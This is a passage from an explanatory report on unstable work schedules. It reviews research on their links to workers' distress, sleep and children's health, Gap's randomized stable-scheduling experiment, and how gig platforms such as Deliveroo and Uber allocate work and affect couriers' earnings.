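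The researchers asked about emergency visits only in the 448 families whose child had asthma or had wheezed. Among these families, parents with on-call shifts were 23 percentage points more likely to report a visit, and parents with a cancelled shift were 22 points more likely. Late changes and clopenings were not significantly linked to visits. Parents who had faced three or more of the practices were 27 points more likely to report a visit than parents who had faced none.

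Quinn and colleagues ran 16 tests, each comparing one scheduling practice with one outcome. Five results were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one. With a strict correction for running 16 tests, only the link between on-call shifts and having any emergency visit would remain significant. Quinn and colleagues did not apply this correction because they thought it would hide real effects, and they call their findings exploratory.

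They also checked whether stress explains the links. Parents' well-being and conflict between work and home accounted for about 30% of the link between the most unstable schedules and wheezing, but for none of the link with emergency visits. One possible reason for the link with emergency visits is that a parent who may have to work at any time can't easily keep a daytime appointment, so the child may end up in an emergency department for something a family doctor could have treated.

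### Friends, relatives and co-workers

Late schedule changes make it harder to keep plans with friends and return favours, and workers who often need a loan or a babysitter may exhaust the people they ask. Unstable schedules also keep changing who works with whom. *The Double Bind of Precarious Work* (Woods, Harknett and Schneider, 2026) examined these relationships among 37,615 workers. Of those with none of the five practices that the Shift Project tracks, 60% said they could definitely count on somebody for a $200 loan or a place to live, compared with 41% of those with all five. The share who felt well supported by co-workers was 57% in the first group and 30% in the second.

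The link between unstable schedules and distress seems to be strongest among workers with the least support. Among people with nobody to call for advice or help, distress was 30 points higher at the unstable end of the scale than at the stable end. Among those with the most friends and relatives to call on, the difference was 12 points. Woods and colleagues call this a double bind, because an unstable schedule increases a worker's need for support while making support harder to keep. Having people to rely on did not weaken the link between unstable schedules and poor sleep, perhaps because friends can't lengthen a nine-hour break between shifts.

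### How much of this do the schedules cause?

If a manager mostly cancelled the shifts of workers who often call in sick, those workers would report more distress than their colleagues even if losing a shift harmed nobody. Schneider and Harknett acknowledge this possibility, since managers can use schedules to reward workers they like and punish those they don't.

The researchers' controls solve part of the problem. Everybody in the sample is an hourly worker at a large chain, and the analysis compares people with similar pay, hours and family situations. The results also held when the researchers compared only workers at the same company, which rules out the explanation that good employers attract happier people. The controls can't account for things the survey left out, such as a long illness or a bad relationship with the boss.

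To explain the whole 14-point gap in distress between workers with and without a cancelled shift, such a hidden factor would have to be much more common among those who lost a shift. An illness that raises a worker's chance of distress from 40% to 90%, for example, would have to be 28 percentage points more common among them, even after all the adjustments. One factor that large seems unlikely, but several smaller ones could account for a good part of the gap.

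Comparing the same people on different days is a better test, because lasting differences between people, such as in general mood or health, can't explain the results. In *Work Schedule Unpredictability*, Ananat and Gassman-Pines (2021) asked 92 low-wage parents of young children to answer a short survey every day for 30 days, and received 2,221 responses, about 80% of the possible total. The parents' schedules changed unexpectedly on 13.3% of days, or about four days a month. On those days, they reported worse mood and sleep than they did on other days.

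Something else that happens on the same day could still explain the link between a schedule change and a parent's mood. If a colleague falls ill, a parent may have to stay late and also work a harder shift, and the extra work could spoil her mood more than the late finish. A same-day link also leaves the order of events uncertain, since a parent who slept badly may take a change harder. But the diaries could understate the harm, because a parent who worries every day about the next change feels worse on quiet days too, and the comparison treats those days as normal. The study covered 92 parents over a single month, so it also can't show whether the effects build up over years.

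Woods and colleagues also compared individual workers' answers over time, using 1,861 workers whom the Shift Project surveyed three or four times. In this comparison, the links between unstable schedules and support from friends and co-workers weakened somewhat but remained. The link with having someone who could provide a loan or a place to live mostly disappeared. Either the effect takes longer to appear than the study lasted, or most of the difference between 60% and 41% reflects other differences between workers with stable and unstable schedules. The links with distress and sleep might also shrink under this test, but Woods and colleagues report it only for support.

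The survey recruited workers through social media advertisements, which makes its overall levels, such as the 54% in distress, less trustworthy than the gaps it found between groups. It can still measure a gap correctly if it over-represents unhappy people equally in both groups. The gap would be misleading if workers who were unhappy and also had bad schedules were especially eager to respond. To test this, Schneider and Harknett ran pairs of opposite advertisements, for example one about having too few hours and one about overwork. The link between schedules and well-being was similar whichever advertisement had drawn people in.

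A more serious weakness is that the same workers report both their schedules and the outcomes. Harknett and colleagues note that some people may describe everything more negatively than others in the same working conditions. Lack of control over start and finish times had the strongest link with three of the four sleep measures, and it is probably the most subjective of their five schedule measures. Control may matter most, but a general tendency to answer negatively would produce the same pattern. Asking whether the employer cancelled a shift leaves less room for interpretation, though payroll records would be better still.

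Timing is also a problem, because the surveys ask about on-call shifts, clopenings and cancellations in the past month but about hardship and asthma over the past year. A shift that a mother lost in October can't have caused her child's emergency visit the previous January. The comparison works only if last month's schedule resembles earlier ones, which is plausible for workers who have kept the same job but doubtful for the many who recently started a new one.

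Unstable schedules probably worsen mood and sleep, though by less than the raw gaps suggest. The link still appears in the diaries, which remove the most obvious alternative explanation. The evidence on children is weaker because it relies on parents' reports and compares different families. A stronger test needs schedules that change for reasons unrelated to the individual worker. Gap made such a change when it gave randomly chosen stores steadier schedules, and workers' sleep improved. The scheduling laws passed in Seattle and Emeryville also allow this kind of test.

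### Is the software or the schedule to blame?

The surveys cover what happened to a worker's shifts, but not whether a program or a manager decided it. If Denise's manager sent her home on a hunch, she would answer the same way as if the software had flagged the store as overstaffed. The figures therefore measure the effects of scheduling practices, and none of the studies above isolates the software's contribution.

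For the Shift Project in 2025, Lynn, Kim and colleagues reviewed scheduling products and interviewed people with a stake in scheduling software about the difficulty of turning scheduling laws into code (Shift Project newsletter, 2025). They studied compliance and didn't measure workers' health. The same newsletter describes a study by Tyler Woods, which found that workers with just-in-time schedules more often felt that their supervisors treated them unfairly and without respect. It would be useful to know whether they would resent the same shift more or less if a program had chosen it. A paper by Schneider, Harknett and two colleagues on the consequences of technology and automation for service workers was on the programme of a population research conference in May 2026.

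Scheduling software could harm workers in two ways. It could make late changes so easy that managers make more of them, or it could make each change harder to bear because nobody can explain it or be persuaded to reverse it. A study could distinguish these effects by following one chain's stores as they adopt the software at different times, and recording both the shifts and how workers feel about them. If the main problem is the number of late changes, a larger penalty for late changes in the software's objective function would remove much of it. But if workers mind having nobody to argue with, employers would still need a manager who can overrule the software, even if its penalties were well chosen.

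## What happened when stores were randomly given steadier schedules?

Gap and university researchers tested steadier schedules in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago from November 2015 to August 2016. Nineteen stores tried to make their schedules steadier, and the other nine carried on as before. Schedules in the first group became only slightly steadier, yet sales per hour of work rose by about 5% relative to the other stores, and workers reported better sleep.

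### What the stores changed

Williams and colleagues first tried out their ideas in three San Francisco stores. On 1 October 2015, before the main experiment began, Gap adopted two of the practices in all its US stores. It began publishing schedules two weeks ahead, and it ended on-call shifts by changing its software so that managers couldn't enter them. Apart from three stores that kept losing their managers, the stores published 90% of their schedules on time.

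Because all 28 stores followed these two rules, comparing them can't reveal what the rules achieved. The experiment measures the effect of five further practices, which managers in the treated stores agreed to introduce as far as business allowed:

- Stable shift structure: the store uses fewer different start and end times.
- Core scheduling: each worker gets similar days and hours from week to week.
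- Part-time plus: a core group of part-timers gets a "soft guarantee" of at least 20 hours a week.
- Targeted additional staffing: Gap pays for one or two extra people for four hours a day in stores that seem understaffed (13 of the 19).
- Shift swapping: workers use an app called Shift Messenger to give away or pick up shifts without asking a manager, and managers use it to post extra shifts.

The researchers matched stores by headcount and sales, then randomly assigned 25 of the 28 to a group. The other three, from the earlier trial, stayed in the treated group. Managers agreed to take part before they knew which group they would join, and only two declined.

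### How much steadier the schedules became

The first two rows below compare weeks with and without the programme, and the other three compare treated and control stores.

| Measure | Without the programme | With the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts that started or ended at least 15 minutes off schedule | 46% | 41% |
| Chance that two of a worker's scheduled shifts start in the same hour | 29% | 34% |
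| Chance that two scheduled shifts fall at the same time of day, spring 2016 | 62% | 66% |
| Workers who reported input into which days they worked | 66% | 75% |
| Average hours worked per week, spring 2016 | 19.9 | 18.3 |

The first row amounts to roughly one fewer changed shift every two months for someone who works 12 shifts a month. That may understate the improvement, because the figures also count changes workers made themselves, which the app made easier.

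Most workers didn't get more hours. Managers put 77 people on part-time plus, and those workers' average week grew from 21 to 26 hours, but they made up only 4% of part-timers in the median store.

Of the part-timers who had the app, 62% posted or picked up at least one shift. Colleagues took 72% of the shifts that workers posted a week or more ahead, but only 30% of those posted less than a day ahead. In weeks when people used the app, they worked an average of one hour less than originally scheduled. A swap between two workers leaves their combined hours unchanged, so the lost hours probably came from posted shifts that managers cancelled because they no longer needed them.

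### Two sets of sales figures

In their 2018 report, Williams and colleagues found that the programme raised median sales by 7% and labour productivity (sales per hour worked) by 5%, or $6.20 on an average of $125. They put the gain at $4,363 per store per week, or $2.9 million for 19 stores over 35 weeks. A larger share of visitors bought something, and those who did spent more, while the number of visitors didn't explain the gain.

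*Doing Well by Doing Good*, the account published in *Management Science* in 2022, reports that productivity rose by 5.1%, with sales up 3.3% and labour down 1.8%. The productivity figure matches the earlier account's, but the increase in sales is less than half as large.

The two figures probably differ partly because the 7% is the increase in median sales, while the 3.3% appears to be an average effect. Suppose three stores sell $40,000, $60,000 and $140,000 a week, and steadier schedules raise these figures to $42,000, $64,200 and $141,800. Median sales rise by 7%, but total sales rise by only 3.3%, because the largest store gains very little.

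The 2022 figures are also more consistent with each other. A 3.3% rise in sales and a 1.8% fall in hours produce a rise of about 5% in sales per hour. A 7% rise in sales with a 5% rise in productivity would require about 2% more hours, but people in the treated stores worked slightly less. The 3.3% is therefore the safer estimate of the effect on a company's total sales. A 3.3% rise would not be enough for the invented shop with the four-hour minimum, which needed 7% even after halving its turnover costs.

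Both productivity figures may understate what the practices can do where managers follow them. The 5.1% is an intent-to-treat estimate, so it compares all the stores assigned to the programme with all the others, whether or not their managers followed it. Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity* also reports an estimate of 16.4%, adjusted for how far stores followed the programme. Adjustments of this kind usually divide the overall effect by the share of the programme that was carried out, which here would be a little under a third. They also assume that the benefit grows in proportion to how much of the programme is carried out. This is a strong assumption, because stores may have made the easiest and most useful changes first.

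Extra staff can't easily account for the result. Gap spent about $31,200 on targeted staffing, which would buy 2,600 hours at an assumed $12 an hour. At the stores' average productivity, those hours would bring in $325,000, about a ninth of the estimated $2.9 million. The budget also seems too small to have paid for extra staff at 13 stores throughout the experiment, because one extra person working four hours a day at each store would have used up the 2,600 hours in about seven weeks.

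### Why people sold more

The 2018 report's main explanation was staff experience. Overall turnover didn't change, but the people who quit treated stores had worked there 10.8 months less than expected, against an average of 25.5 months. The stores were losing newer staff rather than people who knew the stock. Managers also seem to have given experienced workers more of the benefit. Variation in weekly hours fell by 4% for a worker with average tenure and by 6% for one with 50 months. Newer workers' hours did not become less steady as a result.

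*Doing Well by Doing Good* puts more weight on effort and on people keeping to the schedule. One manager told the researchers that workers used to be unsure when they would start the next day, but now had only two afternoon start times to remember and could plan which bus to take. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth notes that when people arrive on time, colleagues don't have to skip breaks or stay late to cover for them, and the store doesn't pay for the extra time. Better punctuality would explain how stores could save labour without scheduling fewer hours, and it fits Kwon's argument that inconsistent schedules can make people late more often.

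### Better sleep, but little else for certain

Before the experiment, Gap's workers slept an average of 6.2 hours on nights when they worked and 7.9 on days off. About half had been short of food, or of money for balanced meals, in the previous month. *Stable Scheduling Study Health Outcomes Report* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) used surveys from before and during the programme to test whether workers' sleep or food security improved.

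Workers in treated stores rated their sleep about 0.2 points higher on a four-point scale than they otherwise would have, an improvement of 6–8%. The Shift Project's surveys found a gap of almost the same size between workers with and without a recent clopening, although the two surveys may have worded their questions differently. Clopenings were rare at Gap, so the improvement presumably came from more regular hours.

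The size of the effect is uncertain, and the usual margin of error runs from about 0.04 to 0.36 points. Sleep was one of seven outcomes the researchers tested, and the result would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for that many tests. Only 48% of eligible workers answered either survey, and the 697 usable respondents came from 28 stores, so they provide less independent evidence than 697 workers from separate stores would. But the finding is consistent with the daily diaries described earlier, in which parents slept worse when their shifts changed, and it remained when the researchers adjusted for workers' circumstances in several ways.

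The evidence on the other outcomes is weaker. Headaches and similar symptoms may have become less frequent, and money problems eased in the analyses that accounted for household income. Food insecurity and conflict between work and family did not clearly change. Stress fell by 15% among parents and 9% among people with a second job, which makes sense because they have the most to rearrange when a shift moves. But parents made up only 18% of the workforce, so the result for them probably comes from little more than a hundred people.

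The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Retail workers' unpredictable schedules affect sleep quality* argues that the experiment understates how much better schedules could improve sleep, because even the control stores had two weeks' notice and no on-call shifts. That seems right for a company that still uses on-call shifts and gives three days' notice. We don't know how much larger the effect would be there, because the experiment didn't test those conditions at any of its 28 stores.

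### Where the instability came from

Customer traffic explained only 30% of the variation in weekly payroll hours. Managers blamed head office for much of the rest. It sent wrong shipment figures and kept changing promotions, and each change meant new signs, new prices and sometimes a new window display. One store had to redo its window three times in a week. Even raising a discount from 20% to 30% meant replacing every sign before opening, so restocking had to wait.

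Visits by company leaders could be even more disruptive. One manager had four days to add 100 to 150 hours of work before a visit, about what seven part-timers normally work in a week. Another used 70 hours to prepare for a visit that never happened. These preparations may also have misled the visitors, because an immaculate store doesn't look understaffed.

Head office didn't necessarily cause all of the remaining 70%, because workers also fall ill, swap shifts and go back to college, and managers make their own mistakes. The evidence against head office comes from interviews every two weeks with store managers, who had an obvious reason to blame somebody else. The 30% figure is also for weekly totals, so customers may still explain much of the variation from hour to hour.

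Schedules probably improved so little partly because the intervention worked through store managers and had no power over marketing or the supply chain. Changing the scheduling software would not stop marketing from moving a promotion either. Head office would have a reason to make fewer late changes if it had to pay for each one out of its own budget.

### The costs that the software left out

Gap's software counted the hours in a schedule but none of the costs that an unstable schedule created elsewhere, such as turnover. Managers usually got 8 to 12 paid hours to bring in a new employee, and all of them said this was too little. Some new hires marked down the wrong stock or left security tags on things people had bought. The cost of these mistakes showed up as lower sales, so it was never recorded as a cost of scheduling.

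Poor execution, the retail term for routine work done badly, was another hidden cost. When a shirt is left in a fitting room, the computer still lists it as in stock, but a customer who asks for it may be told it has sold out. Williams and colleagues cite a study of a department store in which 35% of items left in fitting rooms caused false shortages like this. If a late promotion takes people away from tidying, the store may lose a sale that no record connects to the promotion.

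Managers' time was the easiest of these costs to measure, but Gap didn't track it. The manager of a medium-sized store used to spend three to four hours on each schedule, and cut this to an hour and a half once most shifts repeated. At a large store, scheduling went from three days to four hours. Vendors had sold scheduling software partly by promising to save this time.

### How the error kept itself going

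A company may not notice the hidden costs in its sales even if they are large, partly because low sales feed into the next forecast. Marshall Fisher, a Wharton professor whom Williams and colleagues quote, describes retailers that cut payroll by 5% in the last weeks of a quarter to deliver the profit they promised investors. They can measure the saving exactly, but not the sales they lose.

This example uses an invented store that would sell $50,000 a week with 400 hours of labour. Customer demand is the same every year. Head office allows one hour for every $125 of last year's sales, and each hour it removes lowers sales by $62.50. In one version, head office cuts the resulting budget by 5% once, and in the other it does so every year.

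| Year | Hours, one cut | Weekly sales, one cut | Hours, yearly cuts | Weekly sales, yearly cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | $50,000 | 400 | $50,000 |
| 1 | 380 | $48,750 | 380 | $48,750 |
| 2 | 390 | $49,375 | 371 | $48,156 |
| 3 | 395 | $49,688 | 366 | $47,874 |
| 4 | 398 | $49,844 | 364 | $47,740 |

After a single cut, the store slowly recovers. With yearly cuts, the store settles at about 362 hours, so a policy of cutting 5% ends up removing nearly 10%. Sales level off at around $47,600, but they would keep falling if customers who had a bad visit stopped coming back.

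If wages are $18 an hour and the store keeps 40% of each sale after paying for the goods, by year 4 the yearly cuts save about $650 a week in wages but lose about $900 in margin. The cuts still look successful to head office, because the forecast based on the previous year is off by only 0.3% and sales per hour have risen from $125 to $131. The company's records don't show what the store would have sold with 400 hours, because it no longer schedules that many.

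The Gap experiment did not test this loop directly. The treated stores sold more with slightly less labour, so most of their gain can't have come from reversing old labour cuts. But the loop can hide the costs of instability in the same way. When a store loses sales because its staff are late or its shelves are a mess, the lost sales appear as weak demand in the next forecast. Comparing similar stores in the same months avoids this problem, which is why an experiment could find a cost that years of sales records had not revealed.

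Store managers noticed, but they had little influence. Near the end of the experiment, Gap gave staying within payroll more weight in managers' performance reviews, so using extra staff hours to prevent a problem could hurt a manager's review more than before.

### How far to trust the result

Random assignment makes the basic comparison credible, but with only 28 stores, ranging from about 10 employees to more than 150, a few unusual stores could shift the average substantially. The researchers adjusted for differences such as customer traffic, which reduces this problem. San Francisco's scheduling law covered three treated stores and two control stores during the experiment, so it is unlikely to have favoured either group by much.

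Only two managers refused to take part, so the use of volunteers matters less than the managers' freedom to choose how much of the programme to carry out. A company that ordered every manager to follow it might get more of the benefit, or it might get resentful managers who complied only on paper. The treated stores also had training and a launch meeting that the control stores didn't, so some of the extra effort could have been a response to the attention. The sales figures, at least, came from company records, so they don't depend on anyone's wish to please the researchers.

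The experiment can't show which of the five practices worked. Testing every combination would have taken 32 groups, more than there were stores. Some practices may have done nothing, or worked only alongside others. Core scheduling, for example, could be too rigid without an app for swapping the occasional shift. A designer who wants to add a penalty for inconsistent start times can therefore use the Gap results as evidence that steadiness has value, but not to calculate how many dollars each changed start time is worth.

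Gap contributed a $50,000 grant, the extra staffing and a good deal of staff time to the research. This doesn't seem to have biased the findings in its favour, since the 2018 report attributes much of the instability to Gap's head office.

### If steadier schedules pay, why haven't more firms adopted them?

After the experiment, Gap cut its notice period for schedules from two weeks to ten days, except in stores covered by San Francisco's law. HuffPost's *Steady Hours Boost Retail Worker Productivity And Sales, Study Finds* reported that when the results came out in 2018, Gap had not committed to the tested practices and planned only to introduce a shift-swapping app. It had also begun offering extra hours to existing staff before hiring new people. Walmart went further and introduced both core scheduling and shift swapping, which Williams and colleagues expected to reach more than a million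 workers.

Pradeep Pendem, one of the researchers, said in 2022 that he expected more companies to follow (Christie, 2022, *Study finds worker-friendly scheduling boosts bottom line*). National surveys show little sign of a broad shift. Most of the practices that the Shift Project tracks were at least as common in 2023–2025 as in 2021, and 41% of US employees in a 2025 survey had little or no control over their schedules (cited in National Women's Law Center, 2025, *Collateral Damage*).

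Part of the reason is that human resources can run a scheduling programme, but marketing and the supply chain would have to give up late changes, and the gains would appear in store sales. A company-wide version might also require new software, a cost that the $31,200 leaves out. Payroll savings arrive within the quarter, while the benefits of keeping experienced staff take longer and are harder to attribute to a specific cause.

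Executives may also have good reasons for doubt. A 5% productivity gain in 28 clothing stores may not carry over to supermarkets or restaurants, where customers need less advice. Too much stability must also hurt a store at some point, since one that never adjusts its staffing will sometimes have idle workers and sometimes long queues. Saravanan Kesavan, who led the business side of the study, says in UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Stable scheduling in retail is good for business and workers* that flexibility helps retailers up to a point and then starts to reduce sales. The Gap result suggests that the 28 stores were past that point, but it doesn't show how much flexibility is best.

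Other research only partly fills the gap. Lambert and three colleagues ran an earlier randomized experiment on predictability at another US retailer, where managers who tried to offer steadier schedules often felt that their superiors didn't support them. *The Impact of Schedule Consistency on Shift Worker Productivity* (2024) still described research on the subject as very limited, and noted that the Gap findings rest on store-wide totals. It is hard to tell from those totals whether the same person sells more on a steady schedule or whether steady schedules keep the best salespeople from leaving.

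Gallino and Apaolaza found that the effects of predictability vary from place to place, which is another reason not to use Gap's 5% in another company's calculations. A chain with several hundred stores could get its own figure by giving steadier schedules to a random fifty of them for a year, and could test core scheduling separately from the other scheduling changes. It would need to stop head office from rewriting those schedules, or the trial would mostly measure how often promotions change.

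## How do gig platforms hand out work, and what does it do to earnings and freedom?

A chain store can make Denise's hours steadier because it sets her schedule, but delivery and ride-hailing platforms mostly don't set schedules. They let workers choose when to log in, then use dispatch to decide who gets each job and what it pays. Many workers value this freedom highly, but when too many log in at once, they spend longer waiting without pay.

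### From request to offer

A platform usually starts by looking for a nearby worker. Assigning orders one at a time can waste a lot of travel, so the platform may collect them for a few seconds and match them as a batch. Suppose Tomasz is two minutes from a pizzeria and three from a noodle bar, while another courier, Ana, is four minutes from the pizzeria and twelve from the noodle bar. If the pizzeria's order comes in first and goes to the nearest courier, Tomasz takes it and Ana has to ride to the noodle bar, for a total of fourteen minutes. If the platform matches both orders together, it sends Tomasz to the noodle bar and Ana to the pizzeria, and the total is seven minutes.

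This calculation leaves out how long each courier has been waiting and how much each has earned that evening. Researchers have designed dispatch rules that also even out incomes, but the platform has to choose to adopt one.

The courier then gets a timed offer. Tomasz has half a minute to decide whether to accept, based on the fee and distance, without knowing what the next offer would be. Uber's UK drivers see their own pay before they accept a trip but not what the passenger is paying, and Uber bars them from asking.

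Platforms also record how often each worker accepts offers and how often they cancel jobs after accepting. Workers often can't tell what these rates are used for. For *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) held a workshop with 15 UK Uber drivers. One driver described turning down two trips, getting no more offers and wondering, "Is the system trying to ignore me?" The driver concluded that they should accept the next trip whether it suited them or not, so a suspicion like this changes what drivers do even if it is wrong.

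The researchers also found that drivers whose hourly pay held up after a pricing change in 2023 had slightly higher acceptance rates than other drivers. A hidden penalty for refusing trips could explain this, but so could the fact that drivers who accept more trips spend less time waiting. Italian law forbids platforms to give food couriers less work because they refused a job (Purificato, 2021, *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm*), but a courier would struggle to prove a violation without seeing the dispatch records.

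### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose every delivery pays $8 and takes 20 minutes, and customers in one district place 120 orders an hour. The two columns below differ only in how many couriers have logged in.

| | 64 couriers | 100 couriers |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before each job | 12 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Jobs per courier per hour | 1.875 | 1.2 |
| Earnings per courier per hour | $15.00 | $9.60 |
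| Couriers waiting at any moment | 24 | 60 |
| Platform's total pay to couriers per hour | $960 | $960 |

Each courier's hourly earnings fall by 36% although the rate per job hasn't changed. The platform pays $960 an hour either way, because it pays per delivery and the number of deliveries is the same.

The platform also benefits from the extra couriers. If 24 waiting couriers are spread at random over 24 square kilometres, the nearest one is on average about 500 metres from a restaurant. With 60 waiting, the distance falls to about 320 metres, which saves a cyclist about 45 seconds. This small improvement for the customer costs each courier $5.40 an hour and the platform nothing. The extra couriers also provide cover when orders surge or other couriers refuse jobs. Purificato adds that an oversized fleet lets a platform replace couriers who strike. "They have no cost, but we have cost,"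 one driver told Binns and colleagues, who also note that cars driving around without passengers add to traffic and pollution.

A platform can't let waits grow forever, since couriers will eventually quit and recruiting new ones costs money. But it will tolerate much longer waits than it would if it paid couriers for that time.

Longer waits also change which jobs are worth taking. Suppose Tomasz is offered $5 for a delivery that takes half an hour. If he usually makes $15 an hour, half an hour of his time is worth $7.50, so he should refuse. If crowding has cut his usual earnings to $9.60 an hour, the half hour is worth only $4.80, so he should accept. Binns and colleagues describe the same effect among drivers, who become reluctant to refuse badly paid trips when they know many others are waiting to take them.

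A bonus for consecutive jobs can get a courier to accept a job he would otherwise refuse. Suppose the app promises $6 extra for three jobs in a row without a refusal, and the $5 offer comes third. Refusing it would forfeit the bonus, so the job is worth $11 to Tomasz and he should take it even on a good night. If the platform had instead added $2 to each of the three jobs, the last one would pay $7 and he would still turn it down. The bonus costs the platform no more than the higher rates would.

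Waiting and pay per job may also affect safety. A courier who needs $120 a day has to stay out for 8 hours with the shorter waits and 12.5 hours with the longer ones, so crowding encourages people to work when they're tired. Pay per job also rewards speed. Cutting each delivery from 20 minutes to 17 raises hourly earnings by about $1.55 when waits are short, but by only about 60 cents when they are long. Couriers should therefore be most tempted to ride too fast at busy times, and to work too long when there are too many of them. These are predictions from the pay rules, and measuring the size of the effects would take crash and injury records.

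### Booking a slot with Deliveroo in Bologna

Some platforms limit crowding by letting couriers book time slots in advance, as Tomasz did for his Friday evening. The platform then needs a rule for who gets the popular slots. An Italian court examined Deliveroo's rule in an order dated 31 December 2020 (Tribunale di Bologna, 2021).

Every Monday, Deliveroo opened the following week's calendar to three groups of couriers at different times. The last column shows how many hours Antonio Prisco, a courier who had been in all three groups, told the court he could usually book in each.

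| Calendar opened at | Who could book | Hours Prisco could book |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | Top 15% of couriers | As many as 40 |
| 15:00 | Next 25% | 13 to 17 |
| 17:00 | Everybody else | 1 or 2, sometimes none |

These estimates come from one witness for the unions, but Deliveroo's own witness confirmed the booking times and agreed that the first group had more choice.

Two scores determined a courier's group. The reliability score fell if a courier booked a slot and didn't log in within its first 15 minutes. A courier who logged in later could still make deliveries, but the slot counted as missed. The participation score measured how often the courier was available from 8 to 10 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays, when most people order food. Both scores covered the last 14 days worked.

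One of the few facts in dispute was whether late cancellations lowered couriers' scores. Deliveroo told the court that couriers could cancel right up to the start of a slot without harming their scores, but its website warned that cancelling with less than 24 hours' notice could lower them. Prisco said that late cancellations had cut his reliability from 86% to 81% one July and moved him from the second group to the third. He estimated that he lost at least 11 bookable hours a week as a result. Deliveroo never told the court how it calculated the scores, and the judge, Chiara Zompì, held this against the company because it was best placed to explain them.

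The ranking was also relative, so 85% of Deliveroo's couriers would always miss the first booking time, however reliable they all became. Couriers who fell into the last group probably had trouble moving back up, because higher-ranked couriers could take the weekend evenings that raised the participation score.

Three local unions brought the case in December 2019, arguing that the ranking punished couriers for striking. A courier who went on strike during a booked slot would lose points. Cancelling a day ahead would protect the score, but it would also give Deliveroo time to find a replacement, which defeats the purpose of a strike. Deliveroo answered that strikers could log in and refuse every order. But the app accepted log-ins only from inside the delivery zone, so couriers would have had to travel there to strike without losing points. Couriers with a fever or a sick child at home faced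 the same problem.

The court found indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Italian law protects "personal beliefs", and the country's highest court had already ruled that these include support for a union. Deliveroo said in its defence that it didn't know why a courier missed a slot and didn't want to know. Zompì found that this blindness, as the unions called it, was what made the system discriminatory, because the score treated someone who couldn't be bothered to turn up the same as someone who was on strike, ill or looking after a disabled relative.

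Deliveroo's witness said that the company did adjust scores in two cases, after an accident that affected consecutive shifts and after a technical failure of the platform. In those cases, staff used a program that simulated the missing attendance. Deliveroo could therefore take account of why a rider missed a shift, and the judge concluded that it had deliberately chosen not to do so for strikes or illness.

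Deliveroo also argued that booking was optional because couriers could log in without a reservation whenever a zone had room. Prisco had never found a free slot that way. The company's witness thought bookings were unlikely to fill every slot in a zone, but conceded that they could at some hours. The court decided that being able to log in without a reservation didn't excuse discrimination in the booking system.

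Deliveroo had dropped the system on 2 November 2020, so the court had nothing left to stop. It ordered the company to pay the unions €50,000 in damages, publish the order on its website and pay for an extract in a national newspaper. In *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm*, Lomas quotes a Deliveroo spokesperson who called the system "a historic optional booking model" and said that riders had complete flexibility over when and where to work.

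Zompì objected that couriers could not excuse an absence by giving a legally protected reason, but she did not object to ranking couriers or encouraging them to cancel early. Deliveroo could have kept the ranking and met her objection by having somebody review explanations, as Denise's manager can when Denise calls in sick. The court decided the case in a summary procedure, without statistics on how many hours strikers had lost. It relied on how the rules worked and on testimony, including a union official's statement that couriers were afraid to strike because of their scores.

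Purificato's subtitle refers to "Frank's blindness", after the name of Deliveroo's algorithm. Deliveroo said that Frank only assigned orders to couriers who were already logged in, and that it had no connection with the booking scores. If so, a perfectly fair dispatch system would not have helped Prisco, who often couldn't get a slot in which to receive orders.

### What choosing one's hours is worth

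*The Value of Flexible Work* (Chen, Chevalier and colleagues, 2017; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2019) estimates how much Uber's American drivers, who did not have to book slots, gained from choosing their hours. It uses hourly records of about 197,000 drivers from September 2015 to April 2016.

They relied on the idea of a reservation wage, the lowest pay for which somebody would work in a particular hour. If a driver works when she expects $15 an hour but stays home at another time when she could expect $25, her reservation wage must have changed. Perhaps she had another job or her child was ill. The driver's gain from an hour of work, which economists call surplus, is the difference between her pay and her reservation wage. For a driver who works only when it is worth her while, the expected surplus for any hour is

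(*w* − *r*) × *P*

where *w* is the hourly pay, *r* is her average reservation wage in the hours when she chooses to work, and *P* is the probability that she works.

A driver might earn $20 an hour and have reservation wages of $10, $14, $25 and $30 over four hours. If she can choose her hours, she works the first two. Her average reservation wage in those hours is $12 and she works half the time, so her expected surplus is (20 − 12) × ½ = $4 an hour, or $16 in total. If she had to work all four hours or none, working all four would double her earnings, but she would gain $16 from the first two hours and lose $15 on the last two, leaving her only $1 better off than if she hadn't worked.

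Chen and colleagues estimated that the drivers' surplus came to about 40% of their pay, more than twice what they would get under less flexible arrangements at the same rates. If they had to choose among eight-hour shifts, as taxi drivers often do, they would cut their work from about 15 hours a week to less than 5. Drivers gained most from being able to change plans at the last minute. For most of them, the surplus almost disappeared if they could design their own weekly schedule but had to keep to it for a month. Uber drivers benefit from last-minute changes because they make the changes themselves, unlike Denise, who is harmed by changes her manager makes.

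These figures apply to people who had already chosen Uber. A parent who needs fixed hours and a predictable income probably wouldn't be in the data. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and cite an experiment with call-centre applicants, most of whom would give up little pay for a flexible schedule, although a minority valued it highly. But the applicants strongly disliked jobs in which the employer could set their hours at will. Most of the Uber drivers worked only around 10 hours a week. Someone who drives 40 hours can't choose only the best hours, so flexibility may be worth less to the people who depend on the platform most.

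Uber supplied the data and employed one of the four researchers. Another was a former employee who still held stock options. Their agreement let Uber review the paper only to protect confidential information. The conflict of interest is a reason to check the assumptions closely, but the basic pattern is hard to dismiss because drivers' hours did vary a great deal from week to week.

The study also explains why this freedom tends to lower earnings. Because anyone can log in, pay in a given hour depends on what the least eager driver on the road will accept. Chen and colleagues call uncertain and possibly low pay a consequence of the platform's main advantage. In the delivery example, the 36 additional couriers log in freely, and everyone's earnings fall to $9.60.

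### UK drivers after pay began to vary by trip

Uber's US drivers had the freedom that Chen and colleagues measured at a time when their pay rose and fell with the passenger's fare. In the UK, Uber originally set fares by distance and time and kept a fixed share of 20%, later 25%. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023 and across the country by that summer. The fare and the driver's pay now vary separately from trip to trip, depending on the place, the time, the likelihood of a cancellation and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose.

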